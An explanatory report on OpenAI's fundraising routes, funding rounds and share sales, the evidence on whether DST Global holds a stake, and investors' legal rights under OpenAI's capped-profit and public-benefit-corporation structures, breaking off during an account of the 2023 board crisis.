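# DST Global and OpenAI's fundraising

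## How outside investors have bought into OpenAI

Yuri Milner, a Moscow-born Israeli investor, founded the technology investment firm DST Global in 2009. The firm buys minority stakes in large technology companies, mostly before they go public. Some descriptions of DST Global list OpenAI among its investments, but no known company statement, news report or investor database entry documents such a stake.

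OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and started taking investors' money in 2019 through a for-profit arm that limited their returns. Since October 2025 that arm has been OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests). It issues ordinary shares, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. Under both structures, outsiders could buy new stakes from the company, buy existing stakes from their holders, or put money into a vehicle that buys either kind. The route determines who gets paid and how likely the public is to learn the investor's name.

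### Funding rounds

In a funding round, the company sells new shares or other interests and keeps the money. The price implies a value for the whole company. Companies usually quote the post-money valuation, which includes the cash just raised. *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (Ghaffary, 2025) reported a post-money valuation, so the buyers valued the existing business at $260 billion.

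Sources give two valuations for OpenAI's March 2026 round. Caproasia, a financial news site, gives $730 billion, while OpenAI (2026) gave $852 billion when it announced the close. The figures are consistent because the higher one includes the $122 billion raised.

The announced size of an investment can include money that investors have promised but not yet paid. In March 2025, SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, and other firms agreed to pay OpenAI $10 billion at first and another $30 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI's $122 billion figure was also for "committed capital".

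After a funding round, OpenAI chooses which investors to name, normally the lead investors and some of the others. In March 2026 it named its main backers and then a "diverse set of global institutions including" nineteen more, wording that allows for investors it did not name. Private American companies generally do not have to publish a list of shareholders, so an investor can take part in a round without the public knowing.

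### Share sales

In a share sale, or tender offer, investors buy stakes from employees or other existing holders, so the company normally receives no money. The Information, a technology news site, described an early example from 2023. Investors bought employees' profit units, which were rights to a share of OpenAI's future profits that staff held in place of ordinary shares. The price implied a valuation of about $27 billion. The size of the deal did not become public.

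The company still sets the rules of such a sale. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, gave the terms of the one that SoftBank financed in December 2024:

- SoftBank offered $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of stock.
- Roughly 400 current and former employees could sell, provided OpenAI had issued them stock more than two years earlier.
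- Each could sell up to $10 million. If too many people wanted to sell, current staff came first, and former staff could count on only $2 million.

SoftBank had reportedly put $500 million into OpenAI's funding round two months before the offer to buy staff shares. If it bought the full amount on offer, it spent about three times as much on staff shares as it had in the funding round.

For the October 2025 sale, OpenAI tripled the limit on each person's sales to $30 million at investors' request. More than 600 people sold a total of $6.6 billion of shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. The 75 or so who reached the limit would account for about a third of that. OpenAI had approved $10.3 billion of shares for sale, but about two-thirds changed hands, as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025)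 noted. The shortfall could be due to too few buyers or to reluctant sellers, and the investors' request for a higher limit is weak evidence for the latter.

Buyers' names tend to become public through leaks. An Associated Press story in Newsday named several of the October 2025 buyers, citing a source who was not authorized to discuss the deal publicly. Smaller buyers could easily have gone unreported.

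Existing investors can also sell their shares. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Thrive Capital's first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define it* that the venture firm Thrive Capital was selling part of its holding in August 2026. A private sale like this can bring in a new owner without any announcement.

In the August 2026 share sale, by contrast, OpenAI was the buyer, so no outside investor gained a stake. Сарычева reported in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*, on the Russian business site RB.RU, that the company bought about $7 billion of shares from its employees at the $852 billion valuation.

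### Special purpose vehicles and co-investment

A special purpose vehicle is an entity that holds one investment for several backers. It can buy new shares from the company or existing ones from shareholders. The company's records show the vehicle and perhaps its manager, but may not name the backers. In a co-investment, a main fund takes part of a deal and its manager offers the rest to chosen clients, often through a separate vehicle of this kind.

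DST has used this method itself. According to a fact sheet that Yuri Milner publishes, it invested in Twitter in 2011 through its second main fund and a group of co-investment vehicles. One of them, DST Investment 3, had more than 40 passive investors, including the Russian state-owned bank VTB. VTB's part became widely known only in November 2017, over three years after DST had exited Twitter, when journalists published findings from leaked offshore records. Primack (2015), in *Yuri Milner adds $1.7 billion to his VC war chest*, reported that DST had dozens of other investment vehicles besides its main funds and seldom discussed its fundraising. Searching lists of investors for "DST Global" could therefore miss a holding.

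Members of the public can now invest in OpenAI through a similar indirect route. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) reported that ARK Invest, an American fund manager, arranged in March 2026 to hold OpenAI shares in several of its exchange-traded funds. People who buy into one of these funds own part of the fund, which owns the OpenAI shares. Clients of three large banks had also just bought around $3 billion of OpenAI shares in a private placement.

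### Amounts and valuations since 2019

OpenAI's latest round is still open. In September 2026, the company set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then the target to about $20 billion, after some investors cut their commitments during a fall in AI stocks, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), which summarises the Financial Times.

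By the start of December OpenAI had secured about $11 billion in a first close and had given investors more time to commit the rest. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, cited the Financial Times for those figures, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) also put the sum at about $11 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduced a social media post of 12 November that attributed a higher figure, $15 billion, to CNBC. The $11 billion figure is safer because the Financial Times account is more recent and drew on six people familiar with the fundraising. No report of a second close had appeared by 5 December.

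| Date | Transaction | Amount | Valuation | Who paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Investment in the new for-profit arm | $1 billion | Not announced | Microsoft | Company announcement |
| 2021 | Further investment | About $2 billion | Not announced | Microsoft | Press reports |
| January 2023 | Further investment | About $10 billion | Not announced | Microsoft | Press reports |
| 2023 | Share sale | Not known | About $27 billion | Outside investors | The Information |
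| October 2024 | Funding round | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital (lead) and others | Goldman |
| December 2024 | Share sale | Up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank | Goldman |
| March 2025 | Funding round, in two instalments | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank (three-quarters) and a syndicate | Ghaffary |
| October 2025 | Share sale | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Investment funds and SoftBank | Newsday |
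| March 2026 | Funding round | $122 billion | $852 billion | Mainly Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Share sale | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself | Сарычева |
| November 2026 | Funding round, first close | About $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | Gulf investors and existing backers, on October's expectations | Faisal |

OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in 2025 through a share sale in which about 1.3% of the company changed hands and OpenAI raised no new money. The price a few funds will pay for a small stake in a company is weak evidence of what the whole company would sell for.

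Microsoft was the dominant outside investor in OpenAI from the beginning. Some venture funds invested alongside it in 2019, but in far smaller amounts. The high point for venture funds came in October 2024, when Thrive led a $6.6 billion round. Five months later, SoftBank alone agreed to supply $30 billion.

According to Caproasia, Amazon committed $50 billion in early 2026, and SoftBank and Nvidia committed $30 billion each. Together, these commitments make up 90% of the March 2026 total. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing services and chips, so they have commercial reasons to invest that a fund does not.

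State money from the Gulf has since grown more important. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, helped lead the March 2026 round, and Dina reported in October that investors from the United Arab Emirates would probably be the largest backers of the current one. Venture firms such as Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz have kept investing, but their money is now a small part of the total.

### Where a firm like DST would fit

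Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in its March 2026 round, and individuals supplied over $3 billion. This leaves a little under $9 billion for Microsoft and the 24 other institutions that OpenAI named, an average of roughly $360 million each if nobody else took part. The real amounts surely varied a great deal. DST, which raised $1.7 billion for a single fund in 2015, could plausibly have invested the average amount, but it could not have matched Amazon's investment.

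Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, named DST as one of eighteen "significant investors" in its May 2026 round, listed after six co-leaders. Nine of the 24 institutions on OpenAI's March list also appear on Anthropic's, so backing one company did not rule out backing the other. OpenAI's list does not include DST.

A share sale would suit DST at least as well. Fortune (2010) described DST's strategy as buying shares in relatively mature internet start-ups, and in 2011 DST and the private equity firm Silver Lake began a tender offer for shares in Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. OpenAI's staff have sold stock to outside investors repeatedly since 2023, which gave a buyer like DST several chances to invest.

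### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI also intends to sell shares to the public through an initial public offering (IPO), but the expected date keeps changing. In March 2026, Axios expected the listing within months. In late May, Fortune (2026) expected OpenAI to file a confidential draft prospectus, the document that starts the process, within weeks. Сарычева then reported that the listing might slip to 2027, and by the end of October, the plan was to list in 2027. In the latest account, Faisal puts the listing in the first half of that year.

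OpenAI had wanted to finish its private round before Anthropic listed, because the two companies draw on similar investors, but Anthropic went public first, in November. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion that people had first expected. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest in OpenAI's round.

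A stock market listing would reveal more about who owns OpenAI. American rules require a prospectus to name holders of more than 5% of a company's voting shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth over $60 billion, far more than DST is likely to have held. Smaller stakes might be disclosed later, because large investment managers generally have to report their holdings of US-listed shares every quarter.

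## Whether DST Global owns part of OpenAI

There is no good evidence that DST Global has ever owned part of OpenAI. No known version of the claim gives a date, a price or a seller, so there is no original report to check. People may be confusing OpenAI with Safe Superintelligence, an AI company that DST invested in. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded that company in 2024.

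OpenAI usually names its main investors after a funding round, so the lack of reports is evidence against a large DST investment. It is weaker evidence against a purchase of staff shares, which would be much easier to overlook.

### OpenAI's announcements

The longest known list of OpenAI's investors, in the company's announcement of 31 March 2026, does not include DST Global. It has 28 names: Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, Microsoft, five firms that led the round with SoftBank, and nineteen other institutions.

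The list may be incomplete, but OpenAI described the nineteen institutions' participation as "significant", which suggests a minimum investment for being named. The minimum was probably not very high, because the list includes Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's venture firm, which is smaller than DST. If DST had invested several hundred million dollars, OpenAI would probably have named it.

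A smaller DST investment could have gone unmentioned. F4 Fund, a small investor database, lists DST's usual investment as $20 million to $200 million. The top of that range is well below the roughly $360 million that the financial institutions and Microsoft invested on average in the March round.

Earlier announcements are less useful. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) named only SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon, and said the company expected more financial investors to join. By the end of March, OpenAI had named 25 more investors, including Microsoft.

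The March list also covers only one round. Founders Fund, a venture firm, agreed to buy OpenAI shares in January 2023, according to The Information, but it is not among the 28 listed. DST could likewise have bought shares years earlier and stayed out of the 2026 round.

### Press accounts of the buyers

For most other transactions, the names come from journalists, who have covered well-known investors in fairly good detail. The Information reported that Founders Fund bought shares from existing holders in early 2023 and declined to buy more in the share sale late that year, when the price had roughly tripled.

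Still, reporters have missed large purchases for a time. No one reported SoftBank's purchase of about $240 million of shares from a small group of current and former employees until Mascarenhas mentioned it in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*. Fortune (2025) described another SoftBank purchase, of $1 billion in staff shares, citing one unnamed person. SoftBank was already one of the most closely watched investors in OpenAI, so a smaller purchase by DST would have attracted less attention.

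| Date | Transaction | Named buyers | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Share sale | None known | None known |
| January 2023 | Purchase from existing holders | Founders Fund | The Information |
| October 2024 | Funding round | Thrive, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | Press reports |
| December 2024 | Share sale | SoftBank | Goldman |
| By August 2025 | Private purchase of staff shares | SoftBank | Fortune |
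| August 2025 | Part of the $40 billion funding round | Dragoneer, which led with $2.8 billion, and others | Press reports |
| October 2025 | Share sale | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX and T. Rowe Price | Newsday |
| March 2026 | Funding round | 28 investors | OpenAI |

DST could not have been a direct buyer in some of these deals. SoftBank was the only buyer in December 2024 and in its private purchases, and OpenAI bought the shares that staff sold in August 2026. The most uncertain cases are the 2021 and 2023 sales, for which few names are public, and the October 2025 sale, for which the list of buyers may be incomplete.

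Court records might also reveal an unreported investor. The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many internal emails and corporate documents public, and no known coverage of them mentions a purchase by DST or Milner. But the exhibits that Field described for The Verge came from OpenAI's earliest days, before it had investors of this kind. techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reproduced a later message in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of asking new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. DST's other investments would have made that promise awkward.

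### How DST's other AI investments became public

DST has documented stakes in at least four AI companies, which makes it possible to check how openly it invests.

The earliest of the four was Safe Superintelligence. Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024) named DST as one of five investors in the company's first round.

In September 2025 DST took part in a €1.7 billion round for Mistral, the French AI developer. Mistral's announcement, published by the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts as *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), named DST first among the participants and then listed the existing investors who were also joining. But Orrick (2025), the law firm that represented Mistral, put DST among the existing investors. Orrick had advised Mistral since its founding, so it was in a good position to know. If Orrick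 was right, DST had bought a stake in an earlier deal.

The third company is Reflection AI, an American start-up that raised $2 billion in October 2025. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini, listed "DST" among the investors. Reuters left DST out of its list for the same round but included 1789 Capital, which Wilson Sonsini did not list. Anyone reading only the Reuters story would have missed DST's investment.

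Anthropic is the largest of the four. Anthropic (2026) listed DST among the significant investors in its $65 billion round in May. Fortune also named DST, but its story is probably not independent evidence. Its list of financial investors closely follows the start of Anthropic's alphabetical list and stops at Fidelity, the next name after DST.

The investor list that Anthropic (2025) published eight months earlier, for a $13 billion round, does not include DST. DST may not have invested yet, or its investment may have been too small for Anthropic to mention.

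In all four cases the company, its lawyers or a reporter named DST, so DST does not seem to routinely hide its AI investments. That makes its absence from OpenAI's March 2026 list more significant. But the comparison would leave out any AI company whose DST investment was never reported. All four examples are also funding rounds, so they are weak evidence of whether the public would hear about DST buying staff shares.

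A rough calculation shows how much this difference matters. Suppose OpenAI names four out of five investors of DST's size after a funding round. If DST had invested, there would be a one-in-five chance of its name being missing, and if it had not, its name would certainly be missing. The omission should therefore cut the odds that DST took part to a fifth of what they were before. By the same reasoning, if journalists identify only a third of the buyers in a share sale, the lack of a report should cut the odds that DST bought shares by only a third. These rates are guesses, but share sales are surely less visible than funding rounds.

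### DST's own pages and investor databases

Yuri Milner's website gives little information about DST's recent investments. Its *Internet Technology* page lists nine companies from DST's portfolio, including Airbnb, Facebook, Spotify and Stripe, followed by "and others". The nine do not include OpenAI, or Anthropic, Mistral, Reflection AI and Safe Superintelligence, all four of which DST has backed.

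The fact sheet that Yuri Milner publishes gives a total of over 80 companies, so the nine are only about a tenth of the portfolio. The fact sheet also appears to be out of date. Its list of DST's main funds ends in 2021, and the latest event it mentions is from August 2022, two years before the Safe Superintelligence investment. A purchase of OpenAI shares in 2024 or later would probably not be on either page.

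The most informative database is Dealroom, which ranks the 60 best-funded companies in DST's portfolio. As of November 2026, Anthropic was first and OpenAI was not on the list. Investors have committed more than $180 billion to OpenAI, so it would be at or near the top if Dealroom had recorded a DST investment.

NeuronFeed's *DST Global* lists four funding rounds, the latest being Anthropic's, and does not include OpenAI among DST's notable investments. The same page credits DST with backing 63 companies worth at least $1 billion each, so its list of rounds is incomplete. It also gives DST's "deal flow" as $82.1 billion and the amount DST has invested as over $7 billion. The larger figure must be the total size of the rounds, most of it other investors' money, so it can make a small stake look very large.

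Similar names also complicate the search. Briter's *DST Global partners* is a separate entry that lists 12 rounds and 10 companies. The visible deals include a $40 million Series A, an early-stage round that would be unusual for a late-stage fund. Some of these deals may be investments that DST's partners made with their own money. Someone who searches only for "DST Global" could miss them, and someone who searches for "DST" could mistakenly attribute them to the firm.

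Databases get much of their information from company announcements and press reports, and some, such as Crunchbase, also accept contributions from users. If neither OpenAI nor any journalist named DST, most databases would have nothing to record, so a missing entry adds little to the evidence from announcements and the press. An entry that did list OpenAI would be worth following up, but would only be as reliable as its source.

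### How DST could hold a stake unnoticed

The simplest possibility is that DST bought a small stake directly and nobody named it as an investor. At the March 2026 valuation, $200 million would buy about 0.02% of OpenAI. OpenAI would know about a stake that size but would have no obvious reason to announce it.

Buying from another investor would be even less public. For example, the buyers in the Thrive sale that Stanciuc reported are still unknown. However, investors could not sell in every staff share sale. Fortune's source said that only current and former employees could sell in the one under discussion in August 2025.

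DST could also have joined through SoftBank, which brought in co-investors for about $11 billion of the 2025 funding round. Dragoneer's $2.8 billion was probably part of this, which would leave about $8 billion from others, and no complete list of them is known. If DST was one of them, it would have had an interest in OpenAI's shares, even though many accounts of the deal would have mentioned only SoftBank.

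A stake would be even harder to trace if DST Global held it through a special purpose vehicle. The name of DST Investment 3, one of the firm's Twitter vehicles, hinted at its owner, but a vehicle set up by another firm would lack that clue.

Finally, Milner might own OpenAI shares personally. He could, for example, have bought them as a bank client in the private placement that Axios reported, since those clients' names are not public. A personal holding would not make DST an investor in OpenAI, although people could easily describe it that way. There is no specific evidence for any of these possibilities.

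OpenAI's current funding round is still open, so DST could invest in it. A list of investors at the final close would be the next good chance to find out whether DST owns a stake.

### What a listing prospectus would reveal

OpenAI's stock market listing could follow a similar timetable to Anthropic's. Anthropic announced a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June. The public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), contains the draft prospectus and is dated 26 October, almost five months later. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026), so outsiders had about three and a half weeks to read the filing before trading began.

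Such a filing identifies the large shareholders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) took both percentages from Anthropic's filing. DST's stake in Anthropic would have been far below the 5% disclosure threshold. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, a 5% stake was worth about $48 billion, or roughly three-quarters of all the money raised in that round, and DST was one of more than twenty investors.

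A smaller holder can still be named in the prospectus if it sells shares in the offering. Anthropic's registration statement refers to "selling stockholders identified in this prospectus", and American rules generally require companies to name such sellers, although they can sometimes group very small ones together. If DST owned OpenAI shares and sold some at the listing, the prospectus might well name it, but this section would not reveal a stake that DST kept in full.

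The exhibits are another place to look. Companies going public often file their investors' rights agreement, a contract that gives early investors certain rights over their shares. For example, the *Amended and Restated Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) of Beta Technologies, an electric aircraft maker, refers on its title page to six schedules that name investors, grouped mostly by the round in which they bought. Such a schedule can include investors who hold far less than 5%.

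OpenAI might not publish a schedule of investors, because American rules often let companies omit schedules from the exhibits they file. Even a full schedule would list only the parties to the agreement, who might not include someone who had bought ordinary shares from an employee. It would also name the legal holders, so if DST had invested through SoftBank or another firm's vehicle, the schedule would show that firm or vehicle instead.

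If OpenAI lists its shares, the quarterly reports of large investment managers could fill some of the gaps. DST is known to have invested in Anthropic, so Anthropic provides an early test of whether DST's holdings appear in these reports. The first reports to cover a quarter-end after Anthropic's listing will show holdings on 31 December 2026 and are due by mid-February 2027. If they include DST's Anthropic shares, the absence of OpenAI shares from a later report would be useful evidence that DST had no direct holding in OpenAI on the date it covers. Otherwise, that absence would mean much less.

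## What OpenAI's legal documents gave investors

If DST Global owns part of OpenAI, its rights depend on what it bought and when. Until October 2025, investors held a capped claim on OpenAI's profits. They now hold shares with no cap on returns, but the non-profit still chooses the board. Neither arrangement gave a small investor much formal say.

### The capped-profit structure

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The non-profit controlled the partnership as its general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the profits but do not run the business. OpenAI (2019) described how they would divide the money:

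1. Each investor agreed a cap with OpenAI in advance, set as a multiple of the money invested.
2. The investor could receive a share of the profits until the payouts reached the cap.
3. Anything above the cap went to the non-profit.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the non-profit would get the other $500 million.

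OpenAI expected to offer lower caps on returns in later rounds, when investors would be taking less risk. Sam Altman reportedly said in 2021 that the cap was already in single digits. At a cap of nine times, a $10 million investment could return at most $90 million. OpenAI never published the later caps, and a rule change reportedly allowed the original cap to rise over time.

The cap did not guarantee any return. All investors signed agreements that put the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, ahead of their financial interests, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI was also willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. It warned that investors might get nothing from such a merger.

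Investors in OpenAI Global, LLC, the company that later ran the business, received a similar warning. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), reproduces the notice. The notice said investors could lose all their money and should view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The non-profit's board had the final say. Only a minority of its members could have a financial stake in the partnership, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including whether to pay investors.

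Most investors did not own a direct interest in OpenAI Global. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* described a holding company that pooled the interests of the non-profit, employees and investors. According to Fried and Reiter, this company owned 51% of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft owned the other 49%. OpenAI did not have to file OpenAI Global's operating agreement publicly and did not, so investors may have had voting or information rights that outsiders do not know about.

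### What a buyer of profit units got

Unlike a profit unit, an ordinary share is part-ownership of the company. It usually carries a vote, and its value has no upper limit. Sherwood News explained that outside investors did not own ordinary equity either and were entitled only to part of the profits. Press reports often called all these interests "shares".

The most detailed public source on profit units is OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas was the entity through which staff held their units. Several of its terms would have mattered to an outside buyer:

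- A holder needed the company's consent to transfer any part of a unit, including just the right to its profits. A transfer without consent was void.
- A buyer whom the company did not admit as a member became an "assignee", a separate status with its own rights and obligations.
- The company could force out a member that had more than ten beneficial owners, unless it had agreed to a higher number.

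The limit on owners would have been a problem for a vehicle like DST Investment 3, which had 40 or more backers. Such a vehicle would have needed OpenAI's permission to hold profit units securely, so OpenAI would probably have known how many people were behind it, even if the public did not. However, OpenAI may have agreed to different terms with outside buyers.

A buyer might also have inherited the seller's cap. Under the agreement, a unit's economic features generally passed to the new holder, and staff units reportedly had a cap of ten times their original value. If the cap passed with the unit, someone who paid five times the original value could at most double their money. An investor who bought directly from OpenAI at the same time could have had a much better deal.

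### The end of the caps

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with shares in OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own "the same type of traditional stock", which rises in value in proportion to the company. The ownership split at closing was:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | Roughly 27% |
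| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% |

The Foundation's percentage stake has since fallen because OpenAI has issued new shares. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by former OpenAI staff and legal advocates, put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. That is about 23% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March.

Removing the caps could be worth a lot to an early investor. OpenAI's valuation rose more than 18-fold between the 2023 share sale and October 2025. Ignoring dilution, a cap of nine times the original investment would have cost someone who bought at the 2023 price about half the value of their stake. Because the old caps are secret, outsiders cannot calculate how much any particular investor gained.

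The Foundation gave up its right to profits above the caps. In return it received a warrant, a right to get more shares later, on top of its 26% stake. The Foundation gets these shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price exceeds that target. The new shares would dilute everyone else's holdings, so part of a very large gain would still go to the non-profit. OpenAI has not published the number of shares.

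OpenAI also seems to have simplified when it described a single type of stock. Donovan reported in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, authorises about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series. Holders of preferred shares usually get paid first if a company fails or sells for a low price. A fund that bought from an employee would probably hold common shares and so have less protection than one that invested in a funding round.

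### Who chooses the directors

The Foundation holds a special class of share, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them at any time. According to Fried and Reiter, other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12-month period if holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation agree.

Fried and Reiter doubt that shareholders' power to remove directors matters much, because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain took the power more seriously in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), because shareholders could use it against directors who put the mission ahead of profit. A removal would embarrass the Foundation and might make directors more cautious, but it would not put an investor's candidate on the board.

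Removal would also be hard to organise. At closing, Microsoft held about 36% of the shares outside the Foundation. If votes matched ownership, the remaining shareholders could not have reached two-thirds without it. The March 2026 funding round would have cut Microsoft's portion to about 30%, unless it bought a lot of new shares, so the others could now narrowly reach two-thirds without it. Removal would be harder still under Not For Private Gain's reading, in which the Foundation's ordinary shares also count. A stake of DST's usual size would hardly affect the result.

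Bylaws adopted in October 2025 also made the chief executive harder to fire, according to Shopifreaks' summary of testimony that David Schizer, a law professor at Columbia, gave in the 2026 Musk trial. Firing the chief executive takes a vote of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the non-profit's board was enough.

### What shareholders can vote on

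Under Delaware law, holders of voting shares normally vote on mergers and on changes to the certificate of incorporation. At OpenAI the Foundation can block many of these decisions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists six actions that need its written approval:

- changing the company's governance guidelines
- changing its stated public benefit
- selling the company or a material part of its assets
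- issuing more Class N shares
- creating most kinds of new shares that carry a vote for directors, or giving that vote to existing shares
- changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

The fifth item implies that holders of some existing OpenAI shares cannot vote for directors. Investors might still get to vote on a sale of the company, but they could not force a sale if the Foundation opposed it.

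Shareholders also have little chance of winning in court. Directors must weigh profit, the stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, and Delaware law has no formula for balancing the three. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a weight of a third, or even less. Courts will generally uphold a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did something a person of sound judgment could approve.

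While OpenAI is private, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of it can sue to enforce this balancing duty. At an $852 billion valuation, that is about $17 billion of shares. After a stock market listing, $2 million of shares would be enough under Delaware law. If DST had a stake, it could probably meet the lower threshold alone, but a court would still apply the same lenient test to the directors' decision.

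Fried and Reiter conclude that investors are nearly as exposed to the non-profit's decisions as before. Not For Private Gain argues that the non-profit lost a great deal, because it no longer manages the business and the mission no longer outranks profit in ordinary commercial decisions. These views are compatible because directors now have more freedom to favour investors, but investors have few ways to make them do so.

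### Who decides on safety

Investors' financial interests do not count in OpenAI's safety and security decisions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) listed this rule among the conditions for allowing the restructuring. OpenAI wrote the rule into the certificate of incorporation, which also protects directors from liability for following it.

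The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings without a vote. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays.

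A delayed release could cost investors money, and they would have no vote on it. But the committee's independence is uncertain because the two boards have almost the same members. The restructuring terms required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In November 2026, after that deadline, OpenAI's website still described this as a future step.

The limits of the committee's power are also unclear. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" or the September 2024 board document that sets out the committee's authority. If the definition is broad, the committee could block many commercial decisions.

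If the Foundation neglected its mission, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene. The Delaware attorney general represents the non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. No public official has a similar duty to protect the returns of OpenAI's investors.

### Investors' rights before and after

| Right | Capped-profit structure, 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI Group PBC, since October 2025 |
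|---|---|---|
| Return | Share of profits up to an agreed cap | No cap, but the Foundation's warrant could dilute holdings |
| Vote | No known vote on the non-profit's board | Limited power to remove directors; possible votes on mergers and similar matters |
| Board seat | No general right to one | No general right to one; the Foundation appoints every director |
| Information | Set by private agreements | Some rights under Delaware law; any further rights are in private agreements |
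| Right to sell | Company consent needed for staff units; terms for other interests not public | No public market; full transfer terms not known |

Information rights could matter most to a fund of DST's size. Under Delaware law, a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect certain company records, although investors sometimes waive this right by contract. A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. OpenAI agreed with California to publish an annual report on its mission, with the first due around the end of October 2026.

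Large investors often negotiate extra rights, such as regular financial statements or the right to buy shares in later rounds. OpenAI's contracts with its investors are not public. If DST had bought shares from an employee or through another firm's investment vehicle, it might have none of these rights.

### Changes for the planned listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It had not decided when to list, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). No known announcement since then has changed shareholders' rights.

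The Foundation's powers could still change before the listing. In September, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would remain in place after the listing. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to materially reduce its Class N rights. The notice does not have to be public, but the prospectus will have to describe the rights attached to the shares being offered.

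## What investors have influenced in practice

Investors have few formal rights at OpenAI, but some have used the company's need for their money to get what they wanted. SoftBank and the buyers in the October 2024 funding round pressed OpenAI to remove the caps on returns. Microsoft helped bring back the chief executive after the board fired him. No small investor is known to have changed one of OpenAI's decisions on its own.

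### The 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board fired Sam Altman. It gave little explanation beyond saying that he "was not consistently candid" with it (Foley & Lardner, 2024). The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the decision for OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the review found that the board had given key stakeholders no advance notice and had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. Even Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, could not tell OpenAI what to do, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

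Investors began lobbying almost at once, and by Sunday Microsoft and the investment firms Thrive Capital and Tiger Global were working to reinstate Altman, according to *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return* (Mollman, 2023). The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* reported that Altman had told investors he would want a new board if he returned.

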